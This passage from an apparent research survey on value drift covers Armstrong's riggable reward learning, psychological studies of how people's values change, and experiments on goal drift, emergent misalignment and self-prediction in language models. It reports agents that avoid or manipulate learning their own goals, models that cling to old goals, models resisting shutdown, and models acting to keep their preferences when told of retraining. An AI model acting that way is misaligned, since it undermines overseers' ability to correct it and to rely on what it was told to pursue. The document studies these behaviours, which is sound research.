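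This works only if the agent scores the future correctly. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) describes an agent that is evenly split on whether it ought to bake cakes or kill people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right. Suppose it judges its later actions by its present mixture of values. If it asks, it will either bake a cake, which scores 0.5, or kill three people, which scores 1.5, for an average of 1. If it doesn't ask, it will kill three people, which scores 1.5, so it doesn't ask.

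Current-utility evaluation has this effect when an agent treats its present guesses as its utility function. If the agent instead wants to do whatever is right, and scores each future by the answer it would receive there, asking has an expected value of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks.

### Why a learner may steer what it learns

Scoring each future by the values the agent will then hold creates another problem if the agent can predict the answer to a question about its values. Suppose Armstrong's agent knows it would be told to bake cakes. Asking is now worth only 1, because the agent would then bake one cake. Not asking is still worth 1.5, because the agent stays evenly split between baking and killing until somebody tells it the answer. So it avoids the question and kills three people.

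An agent can also go looking for the answer it prefers. Suppose the pet-protecting agent has to find out whether the town wants it to protect dogs or cats. It could achieve 10 units of utility if the goal is dogs, but only 2 if the goal is cats, because cats are hard to catch. At even odds, it expects

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6

Now suppose it can predict how people will answer. By choosing whom to ask, asking leading questions or waiting until people are tired, it can arrange a 90 per cent chance of ending up with dogs as its goal. It then expects

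0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2

The town gains nothing from this. Suppose the chance that it really wants dogs protected is still 50 per cent, and that protecting dogs does nothing for cats. If the town wants dogs protected, the agent achieves 10. If it wants cats protected, the agent does so only one time in five and achieves 0.4 on average. The true expected value is 5.2, less than the 6 the agent would have achieved by asking honestly. An agent that couldn't predict the answers couldn't have chosen between them, and would have done better. In a learning agent, self-prediction can therefore undermine the values it was supposed to protect.

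Armstrong's remedy resembles van Fraassen's reflection principle. It says that whatever the agent does, its expected future probability that a given utility function is correct should equal its current probability. The pet-protecting agent violates this because it can raise the expected probability that it should protect dogs from 0.5 to 0.9.

The condition must also hold given any further fact. Suppose the agent will be able to make either three of the easy option or one of the hard option, but doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easy. If it stays ignorant of its values, it expects 1.5 from making whichever is easy. If someone tells it that the right option is the hard one, it expects only 1, so it would rather not hear this. Its probability that cakes are right is 0.5 either way, so the avoidance shows up only in the probability that cakes are right given that they are easy.

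Armstrong doesn't know how to build an agent that meets this full condition, and suggests a cruder method that makes the agent indifferent to changes in its values. When its utility function changes from u to v, the agent receives a constant amount of utility that makes up the difference:

new utility = v − (expected v after the change) + (expected u without the change)

The pet-protecting agent receives 8 extra units if it switches from protecting dogs, worth 10, to protecting cats, worth 2, so it has no reason to resist the switch or to bring it about. Until the switch, however, it will sacrifice any amount of what it will later value for a tiny gain by its present values. It also has no particular reason to maintain the mechanism that updates its values, and might build helpers that lack it.

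### Conditions that remove the incentive

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) later gave a general account of when a learner has reason to steer what it learns. It calls a learning process "riggable" if the agent's actions can change which reward function the agent expects to learn. (A reward function plays the same part here as a utility function.) In the paper's example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker, which will bring a reward of 10, or a doctor, which will bring 1. If the child knows that her mother will say banker and her father will say doctor, she chooses her goal when she chooses which parent to ask.

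A child who can do this may act against every goal she might have. Suppose asking her mother loses her 1 unit under either career. She still asks her mother, because that brings her 10 − 1 = 9, while asking her father would bring only 1. Asking her mother is worse for both a would-be banker and a would-be doctor, but she does it to become a banker.

A learning process is unriggable if the agent can't change the expected reward function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with such a process never accepts a loss that is certain under all its possible goals. But it may still manipulate what it learns. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is normally rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if its side loses. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without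 the swap, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

A stronger condition rules this out. A process is "uninfluenceable" if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions can't alter, so the agent can discover its goal but not choose it. For example, if the child's parents already agree about her career, it doesn't matter whom she asks. If the pet-protecting agent's goal is whatever the townspeople wanted before it arrived, no choice of questions can make dogs more likely to be the right answer. Armstrong and colleagues show that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. They also show that every unriggable process matches, on average, an uninfluenceable one in a large enough set of possible worlds, although the matching process may involve reward functions that the designer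 never had in mind.

"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" offers a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, so that the agent can learn what its goal is but cannot change it. If an agent has to maximize whatever reward somebody writes in an envelope in an hour's time, it can write the message itself. If it has to maximize the reward that somebody would have written had the agent never been turned on, it learns nothing about its goal by writing the message itself.

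Armstrong and colleagues tested a version of this in a small simulated world, where an agent could walk to either parent, to some money or to a stethoscope, and lost 0.1 units with each step. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary learner that knew this avoided them so that it would not learn its goal, and took the money. It scored this outcome at 4.9 because its goal was still formally undecided, but the outcome was worth −0.1 by the correct goal. The other agent took its goal from the answer its mother would have given under a fixed routine. It also knew what the parents would say, so it went straight to the stethoscope without visiting them and scored 0.9.

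These conditions are hard to meet. Armstrong and colleagues note that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers would have to settle much in advance. They would also have to define terms such as "asking" and "parent". Even an uninfluenceable process doesn't prevent representation drift, because an agent whose concept of a parent changed might then follow the advice of the wrong person.

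### Values that change and then settle

An agent might also change its values by reflecting on them, without a fixed rule from its designers. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argue that such an agent will use its present preferences to decide what to prefer in future. In their example, an AI that isn't fond of its impulse to be curious may remove that impulse once it can calculate directly which questions are worth investigating, while an AI that loves its curiosity, as many people do, would keep it.

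Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that modifies itself for long enough will probably reach a reflective equilibrium, in which its core preferences change little or not at all. The goal it settles on may look absurd to people. An AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall will notice that having this goal leads to more of these cheesecakes, so it will see no reason to change the goal.

A simple model shows how small accidents could decide an agent's values early on but barely affect them later. Suppose the pet-protecting agent divides its concern between dogs and cats, and each time it reflects, it squares the ratio between them because it is drawn to whichever it already prefers. If it starts with 51 per cent of its concern on dogs, it will have more than 99 per cent on dogs after seven rounds, but if it starts with 49 per cent, it will have less than 1 per cent. After those seven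 rounds, only a very large accident could reverse the outcome.

This agent didn't need to predict its final values for them to become stable. But keeping its original values may have required a prediction, since it began by caring almost equally about both animals and ended up nearly indifferent to one of them.

The prediction that values will settle assumes that reflection eventually stops changing them. If reflection made it prefer cats whenever it favoured dogs, and dogs whenever it favoured cats, the agent would switch back and forth forever. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably expect a capable agent to notice this and stop, but to do so it would need a preference that it held in both phases. The prediction also assumes that new experience stops changing the agent's values. People don't seem to work this way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe someone who drives to the same shop a hundred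 times and becomes attached to the drive itself. An agent that learned as people do could reach an equilibrium and then leave it after an equally ordinary experience.

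## Studies of how people's values change

People learn constantly, without a fixed goal or a designer's rule for learning one, and they cannot foresee what most experiences will do to them. If people could keep their values only by predicting how experience would change them, the values of people who predict badly should change a lot. Psychologists have studied how well people predict such changes and how much their values actually change.

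### The end of history illusion

In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) argued that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change. They recruited almost all of their about 19,000 participants through the website of a French television programme about happiness. In the study of values, 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 rated the importance of ten basic values, such as success, security and hedonism. Some then rated the values again as they would have ten years earlier, and the rest as they expected to in ten years' time. The researchers measured change as the average difference between a person's two sets of ratings, ignoring direction.

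They then compared predictions and memories of the same decade of life, such as the change that 30-year-olds predicted by age 40 and the change that 40-year-olds remembered since age 30. The predicted changes were consistently smaller. For values, the regression results imply a gap of roughly 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread), compared with about 0.3 for personality and 0.4 for preferences. The gap in values was smaller for older people, but still about 0.7 for those who made their predictions at 50 or over.

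Bad memory could also produce such a gap. Jarrett (2013) wrote in *"The end of history illusion" illusion* that the effect would be easier to believe with data on how much people had really changed. Quoidbach and colleagues had made one such check, for personality. An American survey had measured the personalities of 3,808 adults twice, about ten years apart. On a scale where 1 means no change, agreement between the two measurements was 0.52. In the French sample, agreement was 0.51 between present and remembered personality, and 0.65 between present and predicted personality. People therefore seemed to remember the right amount of change and to predict too little. But the check compared two countries and two questionnaires, and there was no equivalent for values. If people exaggerate how different their values used to be, the gap for values is larger than their forecasting error.

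The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg raised a statistical objection, which Berreby reported on the website Big Think. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that each of five things will change: her favourite food, her favourite music, her hobby, her type of holiday and her best friend. Her best guess for each is that it will stay the same, so the researchers would record that she predicts no change. Yet she expects 1.5 changes on average, and if the chances are independent, she is 83 per cent sure of at least one. Ratings of values have a similar problem, because if someone expects a value to change but can't tell in which direction, her best prediction may be her present rating.

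Quoidbach and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They asked another 1,163 people simply how much they had changed "as a person" over the last ten years, or would change over the next ten, and the gap remained. But they didn't ask about values this way, so the evidence that people underestimate changes in their values is weaker than the size of the gap suggests.

Someone who expects to change, but can't tell how, can still take precautions, such as keeping her options open, while someone who expects to stay the same has no reason to. In another of the experiments, people offered an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, while others offered only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier within the week.

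Later researchers have followed the same people over time, though mostly to study satisfaction with life. In 2019, Harris and Busseri compared Americans' forecasts of how satisfied they would be in ten years with the ratings they gave nine years later. Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2020), in *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think*, disputed their interpretation of the data. The magazine The Psychologist reported that Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura had found cultural differences in the end-of-history illusion among about 5,000 middle-aged Japanese and Americans, who rated their life satisfaction, health, work, finances and family relationships. None of these is a value, so a person could mispredict how all of them will change and still correctly predict what she will care about.

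### How much values change in adulthood

Most long-term studies of values use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges ten basic values in a circle. Neighbours on the circle, such as achievement and power, tend to go together. Values on opposite sides conflict, such as power and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and for nature).

People's values can be stable by one measure and not by another. Suppose three people rate the importance of security at 2, 4 and 6 out of 7, and ten years later they rate it at 3, 5 and 7. Their rank order is the same, although all three now value security more. If the first and third had swapped ratings instead, the average would have stayed at 4, but their order would have reversed. A high correlation between two surveys shows that people have kept their places relative to one another, but it doesn't show whether any of them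 kept the values they had.

*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020 that measured nine of the values. The rank-order correlation averaged about 0.53 between consecutive surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first survey and the last.

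These correlations may look low, but lasting change can't explain most of the shortfall. If values changed enough in two years to bring the correlation down to 0.53, and went on changing at that rate, the correlation after twelve years would be

0.53^6 ≈ 0.02

Most of the shortfall must come from something that doesn't build up, such as passing moods or careless answers. If this noise is the same in every survey and lasting change proceeds at a steady rate, the two figures imply a correlation of about 0.8 between people's underlying values at the start and at the end. Earlier studies also point to noise. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) cites an average correlation of only 0.75 between surveys six weeks apart.

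Leijen and colleagues also compared each person's own ranking of the nine values in 2008 and 2020. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.61 across all participants, but only 0.48 among those born in 1980 or later, whose average age was 21 in 2008. A quarter of all participants had a correlation below 0.47.

The average importance of values also changed most in this youngest group. Benevolence, universalism, self-direction and security became more important to them, while power and stimulation became less important. Their average rating of stimulation fell by about half a point on a scale from 1 to 7 over the twelve years. But the group had only 106 members, and the questionnaire measured stimulation with a single item, "an exciting life". The average importance of hedonism, achievement and conformity did not change in any generation, and most values changed negligibly in the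 oldest generation.

People who answer every survey for twelve years may be unusually steady. In the Dutch panel, they made up 24 per cent of those who had answered the values questions in 2008, and were older and better educated than the rest. Smallenbroek and Stanciu used the same panel but kept people who had missed surveys, which gave them 10,860 participants aged 25 to 70. They also found that individuals' values change, and more so among younger people. In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) used two German panels, one of which ran for 26 years, and similarly found that values keep changing in adulthood, but more slowly than earlier in life.

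In the four studies reported in *The structure of intraindividual value change* (2009), when one value became more important to people, its neighbours on the circle tended to rise slightly and the values opposite it tended to fall. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* describes the same pattern in 465 students, surveyed four times between the ages of 15 and 18. The scoring method may explain part of this pattern. Researchers usually score each value relative to a person's average rating, so one value can't rise unless others fall, but the method doesn't determine which ones fall. A person whose values drift may therefore still have values that fit together, contrary to the claim that drift must be incoherent, though she may dislike the direction of the change.

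### Migration, parenthood and war

*Intra-Individual Value Change in Adulthood*, a systematic review covering 25 samples of adults, found moderate to high rank-order stability in values, even through potentially life-changing transitions. Average changes were small and rarely in the direction that theory predicted.

In *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?*, Pop and David (2026) combined 35 studies and expressed each change in standard deviations. Emigrants' values changed by about 0.2 in three of Schwartz's four groups of values. Values changed by 0.28 to 0.46 with time alone, so emigrants may have changed no more than they would have by staying home and getting older. War and terrorist attacks had the largest effect, a change of 0.94 in the importance of security, tradition and conformity.

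The effects differed so much between studies that an overall average means little, and the result for war comes from only three samples. Pop and David report only significant results and don't give the direction of the changes in their tables. They also give a standard error of 5.847 for the effect of war, but their confidence interval implies one of about 0.16.

They also looked for studies of people with newborns, but give no result for parenthood, which is Paul's main example of an experience whose effects a person can't foresee. Lönnqvist, Leikas and Verkasalo (2018) found that new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation values (security, tradition and conformity). Some effects of parenthood may be temporary. A German study, described in the University of Oldenburg's *Does the birth of a child change parents' environmental concerns?*, found that parents cared slightly less about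 the environment and the climate around the time of a birth, but that their concern returned to its earlier level once the child reached school age. One of the researchers suggests that daily life with a newborn pushed the subject into the background.

Small average changes don't refute Paul's point that averages reveal little about a particular person, since large changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

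### When behaviour changes and values may not

The German parents who worried less about the climate for a few years may have valued it just as much during that time. People can stop acting on a value they still hold because they are tired, poor or busy. They can also keep acting on a value after they have lost it. For example, a woman who sets up a monthly donation at 25 may still be paying it at 40 only because she forgot to cancel it.

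Members of the effective altruism movement, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, often use "value drift" to mean that someone has stopped giving or taking part. People in the movement have tried to count how many members stay, using informal surveys. These surveys measure behaviour, which is easier to observe than values. But someone who leaves may care as much as ever about poverty and have decided that the movement is trying to reduce it in the wrong way.

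Such counts can also mislead if people who left are less likely to answer. Suppose that 100 people belonged to a group five years ago and 60 still do. If 50 of those who stayed reply to a survey, but only 10 of the 40 who left, the survey will show that 83 per cent stayed. An organiser could avoid this by tracing everyone she knew at the time, but she might know only 40 people, and they probably aren't typical of the movement. Even if they were, and half of them had left, the usual margin of error would put the true rate of leaving between about 35 and 65 per cent.

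### Lasting values and poor forecasts

The surveys suggest that people's values can stay fairly stable for a decade or more without accurate self-prediction, but they don't show that people can keep their values with no self-prediction at all. Someone who expects to have much the same values in ten years is making a forecast, and if her values change slowly, the forecast will be nearly right. A stronger test would be to ask people to predict their values, measure those values ten years later, and check whether the worst forecasters had changed the most.

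Slow change may be enough to explain much of the stability, but Smallenbroek and Stanciu describe other possible causes. On one theory of personality, adults invest in social roles and identities, such as a family or a career, and then try to maintain them. A nurse who has spent ten years on the same ward, for example, practises looking after people every day. Her colleagues would notice if she became careless, and she would lose friends and income if she left. None of this requires her to predict her values. It might also keep her behaviour steady while she came to care less. We can't tell from the surveys how much each of these influences contributes.

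These studies also don't show whether people endorsed the changes. If universalism becomes more important to someone between 21 and 33, she might have hoped for that change at 21, or dreaded it. It would clearly be value drift only if she had dreaded it.

Unlike a self-modifying agent, people also can't rewrite their values at will. The closest equivalent in this research is a deliberate attempt to change someone's values, for instance by showing adolescents a film. Pop and David found that such interventions changed two groups of values by about half a standard deviation, more than education or emigration did, but they call for follow-up studies of how long the effects last. An agent that could edit itself might make changes of this size as often as it liked. If it changed as much every hour as the Dutch participants did in twelve years, and the changes never slowed down, the correlation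 between its old and new values after one day would be about 0.8^24, or less than 0.01. The people around such an agent would have a few hours to notice that it was changing, rather than the years that the nurse's colleagues have.

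## Experiments on language models

Researchers can run one language model many times from the same starting point, changing a single message or set of training examples, and compare the results, which psychologists can't do with a person. Some experiments measure whether a model keeps to an instruction during a task. Others measure whether training changes how it behaves in general, or how well it predicts its own behaviour. A model can abandon an instruction without any lasting change, so only some of these experiments are evidence about its values.

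### Drift from an instruction

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a fictional investment fund. The system prompt, which contains a model's standing instructions, set a goal such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers then pressured the model with emails and news articles that argued for profit, but never told it to change its goal. They compared the share of its budget that the model invested in low-emission companies with and without this pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 per cent under pressure, the drift score was 0.2.

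The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt only stated the goal, drift scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 if the goal was to cut emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 if the goal was profit and the messages argued for the environment. Adding that this was the model's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

In a harder version, the system prompt contained instructions to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even after 64 rounds, though in the hardest runs it didn't sell quite all of the shares it had bought for profit. The other models also drifted more by keeping old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

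To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues altered the record of the profit phase. When they replaced it with an equally long message that repeated a single token (a word or piece of a word), the models mostly drifted much less. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with meaningless sentences, the models drifted more as the number of such replies grew. The models may have been copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour rather than losing track of an instruction given much earlier. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

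### Inheriting another agent's drift

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, ran the same simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They also measured drift from an instruction, but scored it at each step by

0.5 − 0.5 × (amount in shares that fit the goal − amount in shares that don't) / total budget

An agent that puts 70 per cent of its budget into the right shares and 30 per cent into the wrong ones scores 0.3. One that leaves all its money uninvested scores 0.5, although it has bought nothing that conflicts with its goal.

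The newer models had to maximize profit while messages urged them to care about the environment. Apart from small fluctuations, their drift scores all stayed at zero for 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, which the researchers included for comparison, drifted.

Many of the newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted from the profit goal, and had it continue for ten steps under the same instructions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer test that also involved a temporary goal. Most of the others recognized the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept shares they should have sold.

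Some of this drift may have been misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when the system prompt explicitly stated that it had to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. Recovery also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency room, where the models decided the order in which doctors would see patients, most recovered fully after taking over from a drifting agent.

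Menon and colleagues also reversed the goal. After each model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal, without announcing the change in a message. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the version of Sonnet that reasons at length before acting usually switched.

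A model that keeps pursuing profit has failed to follow its instructions, but it has also kept its earlier goal. An agent would do the same if it wanted to preserve its goals or if it hadn't noticed the new instruction. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations, so a low score for following instructions doesn't always indicate unstable goals.

### Instructions that conflict with trained values

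*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents break some instructions more readily than others. In one experiment, a coding agent was told to leave personal details in users' records so that the data would be more useful. In the reverse experiment, it was told to remove them to protect privacy. Each agent worked through 12 tasks, and the researchers repeated every experiment ten times. In some experiments, comments in the code argued against the instruction, for example by warning that auditors had objected to the personal data.

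GPT-5 mini never broke the instruction to leave the details in when there were no such comments, but it broke it almost every time when there were. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost never broke the opposite instruction, to protect privacy, whatever the comments said. Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes did when comments argued that the full data was more useful.

Other experiments set security against convenience or efficiency. When the instruction favoured efficiency and the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini obeyed the instruction at first. By step 9 it was breaking the instruction in every run, which a check at the start would not have revealed.

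Saebo and colleagues conclude that the models hold some values, such as privacy and security, more strongly than others. This is plausible, but they infer the strength of the values from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. A warning about large fines may also be a stronger argument than a complaint about lost accuracy, whatever the agent values. Some violations were probably mistakes. In one experiment, the agent had to write certain passwords into its code, and the automatic check counted a violation whenever they were missing. A language model that looked for deliberate violations did not confirm the violations that occurred without hostile comments.

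### Leaving a prompted goal without losing a value

An agent can fail to follow an instruction without its values having changed. If a manager tells a programmer to write passwords into her code, she might refuse because she cares about security, or she might forget the instruction, and her values would be the same in either case. When an agent breaks an instruction because of a trained value, as Saebo and colleagues think GPT-5 mini did, its behaviour is evidence that the value is stable.

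*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes two ways an agent can lose track of a goal. In "commitment drift", the goal is missing from the text the agent later works from. In "binding drift", the goal and the things it concerns are all in the text, but the agent no longer connects them. For example, an agent told to protect the dogs in kennel four might lose the instruction, or might still have it but fail to connect it with the dogs it is looking at. Repeating the goal can repair commitment drift, but binding drift may need a clearer link between the goal and the things it concerns.

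Neither failure requires a change to the model's weights, which stay the same while it works. Qwen3-235B resisted pressure when it started afresh but drifted after it was given GPT-4o mini's record. The difference came from the text it was working from, so it should resist again without that record. Value drift, if it means a lasting change, would have to persist when the model starts afresh.

If an agent's permanent memory is part of the agent, as it is on the broad definition of self-modification, then a misleading record can change the agent for as long as the record remains. *Layered Mutability* reports a similar result, in which restoring an agent's old description of itself did not restore its old answers. To protect such an agent's goals, its designers would have to check its memory as well as its instructions.

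### Narrow training with broad effects

Training changes a model's weights, and its effects can reach far beyond the subject of the training. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned existing models, training them further on a narrow set of examples of insecure code. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it with other data, such as bad medical advice. The harmful answers appear without any instruction to give them, so these experiments measure change in trained dispositions.

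Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the effect follows a pattern detectable before training. They studied 12 combinations of a model and a set of harmful examples. Before fine-tuning, they recorded each model's internal activity as it read 822 test questions, and measured how far this was from its average activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for how evil they were. Questions closer to the training data tended to get higher scores. The rank correlation between distance and score averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the original models.

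The correlation would probably be weaker for individual questions, since Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. Their method predicts where the change will be greatest but not what it will be, so someone who didn't already know that training on insecure code makes models malicious couldn't have learned it from the distances alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) likewise report that a model's internal activity before narrow training can predict how well aligned its answers will be afterwards.

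The form of the examples mattered as well as their content. When Li and colleagues presented the same material as code instead of advice, the effect was on average about half as strong. They also compared fine-tuned models with models prompted to play an evil character. The prompted models were no more evil on questions close to the training data than on other questions, so training and prompting seem to produce harmful answers in different ways.

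Fine-tuning can also affect how a model interprets neutral situations. In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained on patterns of action typical of depression or paranoia came to respond even to neutral material with altered assumptions about threat and their own worth. This is closer to a change of character than anything in the trading simulations, though it doesn't show that the models have values in the sense that people do.

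The earliest stage of training also affects how a model behaves. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on varying amounts of text about well-behaved and badly behaved AI. Adding documents about well-behaved AI reduced a measure of misaligned behaviour from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training weakened these effects but did not remove them. A disposition can therefore persist without staying exactly the same, and nothing in this result suggests that the models had to predict their later training to keep it.

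### Foreseeing what training will do

Betley and colleagues found their effect by accident. Developers have had similar surprises. Training on business skills, for example, made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest, and the problem was discovered only after its release. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) tested whether experts could have foreseen such effects.

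In one experiment, machine-learning researchers saw examples from 64 sets of training data, each known to have changed a small model's behaviour in some unexpected way. For each set, the researchers chose from eight possible effects, such as resisting shutdown or answering as if it were the nineteenth century. Many sets had several of these effects, so a random guess had a 50 per cent chance of being right. The 21 researchers whose answers counted were right 63 per cent of the time. A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was right 86 per cent of the time.

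These figures overstate how well the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol could predict the effects. About two thirds of the sets made the small model more likely to resist shutdown, so anyone who gave that answer every time would have beaten the researchers, and GPT-5.6 Sol gave it often. A stricter score counts only the main effect that each set was meant to produce. On that score, random guesses would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, while the researchers were right 21 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 57 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore predicted many effects that the researchers missed, although larger models were not always better at this.

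Choosing from a list is also easier than predicting an effect nobody has suggested. The test didn't include the insecure code, so it doesn't show whether experts would have foreseen the original result. Even a perfect forecaster would have made some errors, because some of the training sets had a different effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again.

Developers may not need a forecast if they can try the training on a smaller model first. The effects in this study came from training a model with 1.7 billion weights, and 82 per cent of the sets had the same effect on a model about eight times larger. But this method works less well for effects that language models failed to predict. When they had predicted the effect correctly, 84 per cent of the sets also had it on all five other models the researchers trained, compared with 53 per cent when every language model had missed it. A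 trial on a small model also can't reveal an effect that occurs only in large ones.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model might predict its own behavior better than outsiders can if it has access to something they lack. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, and took the results as evidence of such access. Newer work tests whether a model can say how it tends to behave across many situations, a different ability that is more relevant to values.

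In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how well 12 versions of models from six companies and research groups predicted their own behaviour. They used nine tests, including tests of bias and of dishonesty under pressure. In one, a user challenged a model's correct answers to exam questions, and the researchers counted how often the model gave in. They then asked the model to predict how often it would give in on each subject. Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never give in on any subject, but it often did on some.

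The researchers scored each method by the correlation between its predictions and what the model did, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. They averaged the results over the models and tests:

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
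| The model's answer about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI agents in general, and the best guide to a model's behaviour was how other models had behaved. When Blandfort and Pawar showed a model the record of its own behaviour, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19. Predictions by a separate model that saw the same record had a correlation of 0.28.

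These averages combine very different tests. On exam questions, models mostly find the same subjects hard, so self-knowledge can add little. In simulated customer-service work, the models differed much more in which situations caused them trouble, but they still predicted their own behaviour poorly. The models may have some self-knowledge, since a model's predictions after seeing the questions added a little to what could be learned from other models' behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar caution that a better reading of the questions could also explain this.

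When the behaviour was harmful, models also predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The larger models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour from a description, although the data can't rule out a small improvement.

Unlike Deep Blue's programmers, who knew how its search worked, a language model has no description of its own weights to reason from. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that it learns from its training text how AI assistants tend to behave, and applies this to itself. Training can help it predict a single answer but not a general tendency. They suggest this is because the model works out a single answer when it reads the question, and may be able to report something about that process. It does not work out at any one moment how often it would give in over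 hundreds of conversations.

### Predicting one's own change

Training can improve some kinds of self-prediction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that models trained on the results of many small experiments became better at judging whether removing a hint from a question would change their answer. It doesn't claim that the models had any special access to themselves. They may have learned how hints generally affect answers.

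Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models became better at predicting the behaviour covered by the training, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before it. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other tests or kinds of prediction.

Repeating the training might solve this problem if each round changes the behaviour less than the last. Suppose a model gives in to 40 per cent of challenges, and researchers train it to predict this. The training lowers the rate to 30 per cent, so they train it to predict 30, which lowers the rate to 25. If each further change is half the size of the one before, the prediction and the rate both approach 20 per cent. If every round changed the rate by the same amount, the prediction would always be one round out of date. An agent that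 defies its forecast poses a harder version of this problem, because it deliberately makes the prediction wrong.

An agent trying to avoid value drift would need to predict how a new experience will change it. Neither of the main studies tested this. Blandfort and Pawar asked models how they behave now, while Ye and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol how training would change a different, much smaller model. GPT-5.6 Sol's success suggests that a model could make useful predictions about its own training, but it would be applying general knowledge of how models learn, so another model with the same knowledge might do equally well.

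### What this implies for agents with utility functions

These models are not known to have explicit utility functions. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues is about an agent that uses such a function to decide whether to change itself. The models with emergent misalignment made no such decision, because researchers chose the training and the models could not refuse it, so their changes don't contradict the theorem. Models told that they would be retrained have sometimes acted to keep their existing preferences, which resembles goal preservation but could occur without a utility function.

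The experiments support two premises of the argument for drift, at least for systems that learn as these do. Narrow experience can alter a model's dispositions broadly, and models are poor at predicting their own behaviour. But the changes had a pattern, since Li and colleagues could predict which questions would be most affected. The argument's conclusion that values change incoherently therefore doesn't follow from a model's failure to predict the changes.

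The experiments also don't show that better self-prediction would make a model more stable. GPT-5.1 followed its instructions very reliably in the trading simulation, but Menon and colleagues didn't ask it to predict whether it would. As with people, a direct test would check whether the best self-predictors changed the least, here by giving the models the same further training. Even then, prediction could help only if the models had some influence over what they learned.

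Narrow training could also cause representation drift in an agent that has an explicit utility function but relies on a trained network to interpret the world. Suppose the pet-protecting agent uses a network to decide which dogs are healthy. If the agent then trains the network only on photographs of greyhounds, which are lean, the network might start to classify normal-weight dogs as ill.

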